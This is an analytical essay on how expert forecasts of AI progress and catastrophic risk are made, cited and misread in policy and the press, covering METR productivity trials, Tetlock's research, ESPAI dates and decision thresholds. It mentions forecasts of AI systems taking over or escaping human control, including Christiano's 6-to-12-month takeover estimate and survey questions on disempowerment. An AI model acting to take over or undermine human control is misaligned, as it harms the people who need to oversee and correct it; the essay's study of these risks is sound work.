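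*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 METR trial in which the experts' error went the other way. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own large software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the details of the study, predicted the tools' effect.

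| Who estimated | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, in advance | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | 62 minutes |
| The programmers, in advance | 76 minutes |
| The programmers, afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The experts were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. More surprisingly, the programmers still believed after months of work that AI had saved them time. Nobody would have noticed the mistake without timing the work and using a comparison group.

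Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. These programmers knew their projects very well, and the projects had high standards for new code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) helps explain the slowdown. METR gave 18 tasks from similar projects to an AI agent working alone. The agent's code passed the automated tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR reviewed in detail was ready to use, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor tests.

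In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), METR no longer found a slowdown with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many programmers had stopped submitting the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. So the experts' forecasts were wrong for early 2025 but may have been only a year or two early.

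Forecasters underestimated what AI could do on tests and, at about the same time, overestimated how much it would help at work. Both errors are possible because a test has a clear goal and an automatic score, while a programmer has to read, fix and take responsibility for whatever the AI produces. Forecasts can therefore be too late about when AI will be able to do a task and too early about the economic effects.

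### Tetlock's experts and the AI record

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on both XPT and LEAP, had long been sceptical of expert forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. Their forecasts were on the whole little better than chance, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-read people from other fields. Forecasters who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own subject.

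Researchers surveyed in 2022 did badly at predicting which tasks AI would master first. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2. The dates they gave also depended on how the organisers framed the question, as one would expect from people without a worked-out model.

On AI progress, the specialists in XPT did better than the superforecasters, although both did poorly. Tetlock's political experts tended to predict more change than occurred, so a forecaster who expected little to change could often beat them. But AI has improved rapidly, and superforecasters who carried over the habit of expecting little change were less accurate as a result. Following the trend would have helped in 2022, but it wasn't enough for the LEAP experts in 2026, because progress sped up.

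Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's combined forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points overall, but by only 0.88 points on the AI questions. AI may be harder to predict than most subjects, or Metaculus may have asked harder questions about it.

The bigger obstacle is how far ahead the forecasts reach. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner write that the accuracy of the political experts fell towards chance about five years out. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within a year or so. ESPAI's forecast put human-level AI 24 years away, and the extinction questions in XPT reach 78 years ahead. No group of forecasters, expert or otherwise, has a tested record over periods that long.

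## How survey numbers are used in policy

People arguing about AI policy take dates and probabilities from expert surveys, and they can choose which results to quote. Adamczewski took a sample of works from the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of citations. Seven of them quoted a date for full automation from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Six gave only the earlier date, 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the seventh also gave the later one, 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

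If those six writers had each tossed a coin to choose a date, all six would have picked the earlier one only once in 64 times. The sample is small, it depends on one search engine's ranking, and every work in it dates from 2024. But the later date was easy to find, since the abstract of the survey's preprint gives both dates. The writers may have thought HLMI was closer to what people mean by human-level AI.

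The choice of date can affect an argument. One of the six works, for example, is about AI and real interest rates. An investor who buys a 30-year bond in 2024 is repaid in 2054. If machines can probably do all human work by 2047, that should greatly affect what the investor will pay for the bond, but if the date is 2116, it should matter much less.

Writers can also choose the survey that suits their argument. They can cite ESPAI's 5% median to show that researchers fear extinction, or the University College London survey, in which 3.4% of answers named existential risk as the main worry, to show that they don't. Karanam draws the second conclusion but says that the value of the answers lay "not in their predictive power". Policymakers can't establish how great the danger is by citing either survey.

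### In policy papers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, quotes both ESPAI dates but describes full automation of labor as something that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". ESPAI's question was about feasibility, not adoption. A labour ministry official who read RAND's description could conclude that researchers expect about 70 years to pass between machines being able to do every job and employers using them.

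Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and each of its four human authors then checked every reference. The two dates are correct and come from the cited source. An ordinary fact-check can therefore miss that a number has been misinterpreted.

The RAND report also argues that the trend towards earlier dates is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because people who trade on prediction markets read the surveys, and researchers who answer surveys read about the models.

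Official reviews can avoid misquoting a survey by giving no number. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government published in January 2025, says that experts disagree greatly about the chance of losing control of AI within several years. Some consider it implausible, some likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the outcome would be so severe. This describes the range of opinion fairly, but a reader can't tell how many experts hold each view or what "modest" means.

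Some economic models of AI policy assume a much higher chance of catastrophe than surveys report. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares developers who race one another with developers who follow a common rule. Its baseline is a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A lower case uses 25%, from another group of forecasters. The paper cites medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers, but neither case uses them.

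This choice strongly affects the results. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points in the baseline and by 21 in the lower case. If racing carried only a 5% risk, no rule could lower that risk by more than 5 points, and one of the model's calibration assumptions can't hold when that risk is below about 11.8%.

The paper's reason for using higher figures is that its probability applies to development at full speed, while survey respondents also had to consider slow development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* supports the idea that speed matters, because experts saw about five times as much risk of a deadly global catastrophe from AI under rapid progress as under slow progress. But if the overall risk is 5% and rapid progress is five times as dangerous as slow progress, the risk under rapid progress can be at most 25%, and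 it would be that high only if rapid progress were very unlikely. This is a rough check because the sources define catastrophe differently, but it suggests that the 75% figure reflects a disagreement with the surveyed researchers and not just a different assumption about speed.

The same 75% appears in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which says that it comes from a "worked example". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calls it simply the group's probability of catastrophe. Both papers work with cumulative hazard, which adds up over time and is related to the probability $p$ by

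$$H = -\ln(1-p).$$

A probability of 75% corresponds to a hazard of 1.386, and 5% to 0.051. The higher probability is 15 times the lower one, but its hazard is 27 times as high, so replacing a survey median with the worked example changes the model's input by more than the ratio of the probabilities.

Survey results also reach officials directly. In *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security*, Verman and Karlen (2026) describe a meeting about the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of 111 national security professionals. They present the survey as evidence of how decision-makers think about AI, which is a reasonable use. Officials would be mistaken to treat it as independent evidence about AI itself, because they may have formed their own opinions by talking to people like those surveyed.

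The online summary of the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues says the survey reveals "urgent concerns over AI catastrophic risks". Most respondents, however, put the chance of extinction below 1%. The two findings are compatible, since a catastrophe can be far smaller than extinction, but someone who reads only the summary will probably imagine higher extinction estimates than the respondents gave.

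### In the press

Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), a Defense One web article published on 19 November, has the subtitle "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The forecasts came from a few people and small groups, though a reader could easily assume they came from a survey of the field. One of the groups, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, which is still later than the subtitle's "next year".

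According to Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. The group relied on a METR report about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Tadepalli disagrees with the forecast, arguing that the report is evidence about automating AI research but doesn't show that the automated research would soon produce superintelligence. The difficulty of collecting data in other fields might still hold up progress.

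Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the METR report also led several other people to reconsider their forecasts. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz notes that many others are sceptical. Those who reconsidered were all responding to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

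The word "may" makes the subtitle hard to fault but nearly uninformative. ESPAI's combined forecast from 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so a newspaper could have written almost the same headline about that survey. Including a probability would have distinguished the two forecasts.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes the opposite error. The article correctly reports that half of ESPAI's respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. But its headline says the survey's figures are too high, while the article relies on Thomas Dietterich's objection to how the questions are framed. Showing exaggeration would require neutral wording that produced lower answers, or an independent estimate of the risk. The article also reports that Dietterich was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions, which makes him an example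 of a researcher whose opinion of the survey kept his answers out of it.

### Rules in other fields

Other fields have spent decades working out how to use expert judgment in public decisions. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has questioned experts on climate and energy, set out the main lessons in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014). He says analysts should use expert judgment only when the best available research leaves too much uncertainty for a timely decision, not as a cheap substitute for research, and only on subjects where some people have knowledge that helps them predict. He also advises against automatically combining the answers of experts who disagree about the underlying science. It can be more useful to run the analysis separately with each expert's answers and see whether the decision changes.

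Nuclear regulators in the United States learned a similar lesson from estimates of earthquake hazard. In the 1980s, two large studies of nuclear plants in the eastern half of the country produced very different average hazard estimates for the same sites. In one study, a single ground-motion expert's estimates had sharply raised the mean. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which government and industry set up to sort out the differences, concluded in 1997 that many of the likely pitfalls were procedural rather than scientific. Its process requires experts to examine the available evidence and challenge one another in order to capture the centre, body and range of defensible interpretations. In the more demanding versions, a separate panel reviews the work while it is under way and can ask for changes.

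| Field | Source of the rules | What has to be on record |
|---|---|---|
| Food safety in the European Union | European Food Safety Authority's guidance on expert knowledge elicitation (2014) | The question, the choice of experts, the evidence they received, the method and the combined result, with individual answers kept anonymous |
| Earthquake hazard at US nuclear sites | The 1997 committee and later guidelines from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The evidence considered, the technical reasons for each model and its weight, and the reviewers' conclusions |
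| Climate change | Guidance note for authors of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (2010) | A "traceable account" of how the authors judged the evidence, with their confidence stated separately from any probability |

It would be especially helpful for AI forecasts to report confidence separately from probability, as the climate panel does. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and nearly everyone has high confidence in that number. ESPAI's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 is written the same way, but the evidence for it is far weaker. The panel normally gives a probability only for findings in which it has high confidence, and it has to say so when it makes an exception. For example, its 2021 report presented sea-level projections that drew on expert judgment about ice sheets separately and labeled them "low confidence".

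ESPAI meets some of these standards, because it publishes its questions, methods and anonymised answers. But its thousands of respondents spend about 16 minutes each on the survey, so they can't supply the written technical reasons that a seismic study needs. A bigger difference is that the food authority and the climate panel apply their rules to the sentences that officials will read, while AI survey results usually reach officials through other writers, who don't have to follow such rules.

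### When the disagreement matters

A decision often depends only on whether a risk is above some threshold. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss $L$, and a measure that costs $C$ would remove a share $r$ of the risk. The measure is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe $p$ is greater than

$$p^* = \frac{C}{rL}.$$

This example values the loss from human extinction at $1,000 trillion, about eight years of the world's economic output. That is obviously too low a value for everyone's lives, but it makes the arithmetic easy. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk is then worth a cost of $100 billion if the risk is at least 0.1%, $1 trillion if it is at least 1%, and $10 trillion if it is at least 10%. The table compares these thresholds with answers from several surveys, ignoring differences in their deadlines and wording.

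| Estimate | Above 0.1%? | Above 1%? | Above 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates answering in odds: 1 in 30 million | No | No | No |
| Superforecasters in the XPT: 0.38% | Yes | No | No |
| National security professionals: mostly below 1% | Unclear | No | No |
| Experts on AI in the XPT: 3% | Yes | Yes | No |
| ESPAI, general question, median: 5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| ESPAI, loss of control, median: 10% | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
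| ESPAI, general question, mean: 16.2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI safety leaders, risk from any cause: 25% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The decision on the cheapest measure is the same whether the superforecasters or the safety leaders are right, even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 60. Debating whether the risk is 3% or 16% would therefore be a waste of time when making that decision. Only the estimate from the graduates who answered in odds would clearly justify rejecting the measure.

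At a threshold of 1%, the choice of experts matters, because most of the AI specialists' estimates would justify the measure and the superforecasters' would not. At 10%, the decision depends on whether the policymaker uses the median or the mean answer to ESPAI's general question, since the median is below the threshold and the mean is above it. The mean is better for calculating expected losses if the policymaker thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right. But it depends heavily on the quarter of respondents who gave the highest answers, and a policymaker who doubts those answers has reason to prefer a lower figure.

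The example also shows that ordinary regulation rarely requires a precise estimate of extinction risk. A rule that cost $10 billion and removed a tenth of the risk would have a threshold of 0.01%. Precision matters much more for a policy like a long halt to AI development, which might cost trillions of dollars.

The threshold may be as uncertain as the risk. If a measure removes only 1% of the risk instead of 10%, its threshold rises tenfold, and no survey of extinction estimates can show which figure is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies this as a gap in the evidence and notes that it is difficult to decide when models are likely enough to undermine human control to justify mandatory safeguards. The RAND report argues that forecasters should give estimates for different policies, because a forecast that an event has a 20% chance of happening gives little information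 about whether a particular policy would change that chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of slow and rapid progress is a step in that direction. If a policy could turn a rapid world into a slow one, and this really cut the risk by 80%, the threshold for a measure costing $10 trillion would fall from 10% to 1.25%. But the experts were comparing two possible worlds, and a world where AI develops slowly because the technology is difficult could be safer than one where governments hold it back and some developers break the rules. The forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of the population.

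Governments can base some decisions on events instead of forecasts. RAND suggests setting triggers in advance, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Governments would prepare plans now and act when a trigger occurs. If progress is very fast, there may be too little time between the trigger and the danger, so even this approach requires some guess about speed.

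### Whether a rough number is enough

AI Impacts argues that the survey results justify serious investigation even if the forecasts are unreliable. The threshold example can show when that is true. Suppose a government is considering the $1 trillion measure, which is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%, and thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. At 5%, the measure prevents an expected loss of $5 trillion, for a net gain of $4 trillion. At 0.1%, it prevents an expected loss of $0.1 trillion, for a net loss of $0.9 trillion.

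Without more information, the government should adopt the measure, because the average net gain is $1.55 trillion. If it could find out the true risk first, it would adopt the measure only if the risk was 5%, for an average gain of $2 trillion. The information is therefore worth $450 billion. No research project would be certain to settle the matter, but a 1% chance of doing so would be worth $4.5 billion. Research on the risk would be worth nothing for the $10 trillion measure, which the government would reject whether the risk was 5% or 0.1%.

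So a rough number can justify research if some plausible answers are above the threshold and others are below it. The survey only has to show that both kinds of answer are plausible, which is much easier than finding the right one.

A critic can reply that this makes it too easy to justify investigating anything. People who answer in percentages seldom give numbers as small as one in a million, so a survey about almost any imagined disaster might produce a median of 1% or 2%. This objection is serious, but researchers could test it by asking some respondents about a catastrophe that nobody has good reason to expect, using the same wording and answer format. The AI figure would be little reason to investigate if the median for that catastrophe was also 5%, and a stronger reason if it was 0%.

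Another objection is that a number gives a guess false precision. Once "5%" is in a policy paper, somebody can multiply it by the world's population or put it into a model, and the result will look like a measurement. But replacing the number with words doesn't solve the problem. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of an expert committee that advised the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to certain words. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude among members. Two officials could agree that a disaster is "unlikely" while one means 20% and the other means one in a million.

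A range is better than a single figure. "Between 0.4% and 25%, depending on which experts one asks" sounds less impressive than "5%", but it can still be compared with a threshold of 0.1%. It also shows that the survey is too imprecise to help choose between policies with thresholds of 4% and 6%.

### What a citation should state

A survey citation should give the date, the population invited, the response rate, the exact question, the spread of the answers and the results of any alternative wordings. The date keeps readers from taking a 2023 opinion as current. The population and response rate show whose opinion it is, which the word "experts" does not. Quoting the exact question would have prevented RAND's error about full automation. The spread shows the disagreement behind an average, and the results of alternative wordings show how much the answer might depend on the phrasing.

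Adamczewski suggests wording for anyone who cites ESPAI's dates. His full version gives two dates from his reanalysis, 2048 for a 20% chance and 2103 for an 80% chance, along with the range of answers from the middle half of experts. He urges writers not to give only the year with a 50% chance, and says they can round the two dates to 2050 and 2100 without losing anything.

That is a big improvement on "human-level AI by 2047", mainly because it includes the spread. But it leaves out the survey's year and response rate, and it hides the largest wording effect in the data by merging tasks with occupations. He offers writers in a hurry a shorter sentence, in which experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This omits the probabilities, so readers can't tell that his forecast leaves a 40% chance of a date outside that period.

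*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closer to a model citation. It reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate fell in the 40–60% range. For comparison, it quotes ESPAI's extinction question in full, with the number of answers, the median and the mean. It then lists reasons the audience's figure was so much higher, including that people had chosen to attend, that the question had an extra condition, and that more than two years had passed. It mentions that ESPAI used other wordings, but the comparison doesn't include their results or the response rate.

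A complete citation can still be short. For the extinction figure, a policy paper could write:

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% of those it reached replied. It asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half gave 5% or more, and at least two in five gave 10% or more. The median answer to a version about losing control of AI was 10%.

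For the automation date, it could write:

In the same survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. When respondents were asked directly when the chance for every task would reach 50%, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away.
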